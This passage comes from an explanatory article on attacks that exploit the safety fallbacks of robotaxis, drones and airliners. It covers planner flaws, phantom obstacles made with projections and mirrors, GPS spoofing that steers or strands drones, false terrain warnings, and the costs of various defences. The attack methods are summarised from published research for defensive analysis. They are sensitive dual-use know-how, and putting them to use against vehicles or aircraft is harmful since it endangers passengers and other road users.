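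PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one simulation, the car waited indefinitely at an empty four-way stop because the planner treated parked bicycles beside the road as traffic that had arrived first. In another, the car stayed out of an empty lane because a vehicle was following closely behind.

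Better sensors would not have prevented these stops. The team also drove a real car past a box and a rubbish bin and fed the recorded lidar data to Autoware. In every frame, Autoware detected both objects correctly and decided to stop. Of the nine flaws, one was probably a programming mistake, and the other eight came from overly cautious safety margins or assumptions about what other road users intended to do.

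The tested software is now several years old, and nobody outside the robotaxi companies can run the same search on their planners. But Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that weren't blocking its way. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner was at fault. The car called remote staff twice, and their help made things worse.

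### Phantom obstacles

Nassi and colleagues showed in 2020 that projected images of pedestrians or road signs can fool the cameras of driver-assistance systems, as *Ghost Attack* (2026) summarises. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hid phantom road signs in printed advertisements. It notes that the same fake is more dangerous to a more automated car, because a simple assistance system may only sound a false warning, while a Level 2 system may brake suddenly or swerve.

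Researchers have since extended the idea to lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to create phantom obstacles for a vehicle running Autoware. In one arrangement, the phantom appeared only when the vehicle was a few metres away, and the vehicle came to an extremely abrupt stop. In another, the phantom appeared earlier, and the vehicle slowed briefly before stopping. According to the study, a flickering phantom could make a car alternate between braking and driving on.

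*PHANTOM* (2025) tested distorted images that look like solid objects from a particular viewpoint. In the CARLA driving simulator, they fooled the detector every time in daylight from 7 to 8 metres away. According to the study, this forces emergency braking at 50 mph (80 km/h) and risks a rear-end collision.

The danger of that braking depends on what the car does after it passes the image. A car travelling at 22.4 m/s that starts braking at 8 m/s² from 8 metres away reaches the image 0.4 seconds later, still moving at about 19 m/s. If it then releases the brakes, the driver behind sees little more than a flash of brake lights. If the software latches the emergency stop, so that braking continues past the image, the car comes to rest about 23 metres further on, and a close follower may hit it.

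### Drones whose failsafe helps the attacker

An attacker can trigger a drone's fallback by drowning out satellite signals (jamming) or replacing them with forged ones that give a false position (spoofing). *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Huang and Yang made a drone land in 2015 by forging a position inside a no-fly zone.

Noh and colleagues studied how four consumer drones reacted to losing satellite navigation. All four switched to hovering without it, and three returned to satellite navigation as soon as they received a usable signal, even a forged one. The designers had expected gaps in reception between tall buildings but had not considered spoofing. In field tests and simulations, the team could then steer the drones in a chosen direction, with errors of less than 20 degrees for the least accurate model and 3 degrees for the best. They aimed to remove hostile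 drones from places such as airports.

The fourth drone, the 3DR Solo, compared its satellite speed with its motion sensors ten times a second and entered its failsafe after more than ten errors. It then stayed in the failsafe, so forged signals could no longer steer it, although the team could still steer it with false data too slight to trigger the failsafe. But about a second of bad data was enough to leave the drone hovering while its battery drained. An attacker may be able to strand a drone that stays in its failsafe, or capture one that recovers automatically. Lost-link logic raises the same problem, since an attacker can jam a drone's control link to send it home against its operator's wishes.

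### False terrain warnings in airliners

Airliners carry a terrain awareness and warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If a forged signal makes the aircraft appear to be near a mountain, the system may sound a "Pull up!" warning even though the aircraft is at a safe height.

EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin of 3 July, reports false terrain warnings in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some crews responded with steep climbs that they had not coordinated with air traffic control. At 4,000 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs through the usual 1,000 feet of vertical separation in 15 seconds, so a false terrain warning can lead a crew to climb towards another aircraft. The bulletin also notes that terrain warnings take priority over traffic warnings, so a real warning about the other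 aircraft would have lower priority than the false one.

GPS interference has become common. The international airline association IATA estimated that aircraft lost GPS 59 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). Between 2023 and 2025, spoofing reports to IATA rose by 193% and jamming reports by 67%, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The true number may be 50 times higher. EASA's list for the week to 25 November 2026 includes 43 affected airspace regions, with Ankara first.

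Crews can switch off the part of the system that checks for terrain ahead. In 2024, the GPS Spoofing Workgroup suggested doing this at cruising altitude if the airline has an approved procedure. At 35,000 feet this adds almost no risk, because no mountain is that high. But the crew has to remember to switch it back on before descending, and EASA warns that a false position can persist after the aircraft has left the affected area, including during the approach.

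Near the ground, crews can't assume that a warning is false. Under the react-or-continue rule, even a 1% chance that a terrain warning is real justifies a climb, because a crash is so much worse than an unnecessary go-around. But a crew that has heard ten false warnings that month may still hesitate, so repeated false alarms can weaken a protection even while it remains switched on.

### Why raising the threshold is a poor defence

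The obvious response to false alarms is to demand stronger evidence before reacting. This resists weak attacks, but it also lets real hazards through.

Suppose a fleet meets 100 real hazards a year. With a higher threshold, its cars would ignore 40% of attempted attacks but miss ten more of the hazards. In the earlier example, stopping in a live lane causes 200 units of harm and driving into a real hazard causes 1,000. Each ignored attack therefore saves 200 units and each missed hazard costs an extra 800. For $N$ attempted attacks a year, the higher threshold pays off if

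$$0.4N \times 200 > 10 \times 800,$$

which means more than 100 attempts, or at least as many attacks as real hazards. If the car's first reaction is to slow down, which causes 10 units of harm and prevents 600, the figure rises to about 1,475. A milder reaction makes a sensitive threshold affordable, because the attacker gains so little from setting it off.

The calculation also favors the higher threshold too much, because it assumes that attackers won't adapt. They can build a more convincing phantom, whereas a real hazard doesn't become easier to detect. The higher threshold may then no longer prevent needless fallbacks, but it would still cause the system to miss real hazards.

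Cars that yield too little also cause problems. An officer had to steer into the path of a Waymo that tried to pass police on Interstate 280, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The reason it did so is unknown, but a car designed to get around protesters and their cones could try to pass police more often.

### Defences and their costs

A second type of sensor can expose some phantoms. A projected pedestrian has no depth, so lidar should find nothing there. Mirrors are harder to counter because a camera may see the reflected car too. *MirrorGuard* (2026) is designed to remove such phantoms from lidar data, even when the attacker knows exactly how it works. It doesn't address attacks that hide real objects, and any filter that deletes obstacles needs thorough testing to show that it keeps the real ones. Waiting for confirmation also lengthens the stopping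 distance. These defenses don't help when the attack uses real obstacles, such as cones, crowds or boxes.

Graded reactions work against attacks that use real objects as well as phantoms. If a phantom lasts one second, gentle braking at 2 m/s² slows the car by only 2 m/s, while full braking slows it by 8 m/s. Wan and colleagues suggest safety margins that shrink at lower speeds, so a car could creep between two boxes where it would now stop permanently. The attack would then cause only a short delay. But the car would have to pass close to objects that might move, and a suitable margin depends on the car's size, the road and the traffic.

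Unless it is boxed in on all sides, a car can also continue to a better stopping place. One that has braked for a phantom on an exit ramp could roll slowly to the shoulder, and one with a violent person beside it could drive a few streets before stopping again. In the second case, a remote agent might allow the car to edge away at walking pace, but the same permission could let it push into a crowd, and the Cruise collision showed the danger of moving a car with someone underneath it.

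Operators can limit how many vehicles a single signal can stop. If a stop command reaches a fleet in ten groups, one minute apart, staff have time to cancel a false command before it reaches every group, but after a genuine one the last group keeps driving for nine minutes. A forged emergency order in California could also empty a district of robotaxis, so the operator has to verify the caller within the two minutes that the rules allow for redirecting the cars.

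Spare staff can handle only so many trapped cars, and someone still has to go and remove the cones. In the earlier fleet with ten remote agents, ordinary requests take up two-thirds of the agents' time. If each trapped car needs ten minutes of an agent's attention, 20 trapped cars an hour use up the rest. A separate team for vandalism would keep those calls from delaying other cars, but it would often be idle.

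A system should recover quickly, but only after checking that the signal or command is genuine. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, describes a drone receiver that finds the genuine satellite signals during an attack and estimates the true position from them. With such a receiver, designers might not have to choose between a drone that is easy to capture and one that is easy to strand. For airliners, a workshop held by IATA and EASA called for fewer false terrain warnings and for equipment that recovers quickly after interference, according to GPS World's *IATA and EASA release joint strategy to counter GNSS interference risks*. EASA's *Protecting the backbone of aviation* reports that major avionics upgrades were well under way by July 2026. Until they are in service, EASA recommends keeping ground-based navigation aids working and making sure that an aircraft's backups don't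 depend on satellites.

Legal deterrence has been weak so far. Waymo asked for charges in seven of the Denver cases, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, but the district attorney's office called the attacks a civil matter because they had caused no damage. Waymo put its cleaning costs at up to $2,000. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that officials were still considering the case in early December. A law against deliberately immobilising a driverless vehicle would address the harm better than one that requires damage, especially when passengers are inside. It would have to let police and firefighters stop the cars. Controls on the sale of jammers may deter individuals, but not armed forces.

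### How serious the threat is

Deliberately stopping automated cars on public roads is easy, and the disruption has mostly been minor. The known cases involved between one and 50 cars, usually for minutes. The danger to trapped passengers is more serious, and operators have not shown that they can get help to them quickly. The accidental stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan show how much harm could result from a trigger that stops many cars at once, but there is no public evidence that anyone has set one off on purpose. That would probably take access to an operator's systems or network, which is much harder than stopping a car with a traffic cone.

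Deliberately triggered phantom braking on fast roads has been shown only in laboratory tests. The tests show that the software can react dangerously, but most used simulators or open-source systems. They don't show how often an attack would work on a commercial car with several types of sensor. An attacker could also cause a crash in cruder ways, which would endanger human drivers as much as automated cars. The main advantage of a phantom to an attacker is that it can target only automated cars and leave little evidence.

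Aircraft frequently encounter interference with satellite navigation, although most of it occurs near conflict zones and airliners are probably not the intended targets. In its July bulletin, EASA does not class the interference as an "unsafe condition" that would justify mandatory action, but it leaves that option open. EASA (2026) also says that aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation, but with less resilience. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more robust navigation, writes that people have already died because of interference.

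Accident statistics can't settle the disagreement. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a rate slightly above the five-year average but below the 2024 rate. A few more accidents would barely change these figures, and near misses caused by uncoordinated climbs wouldn't appear in them. EASA therefore asks operators to report every spoofing event, but doesn't require them to report jamming that had no effect on safety.
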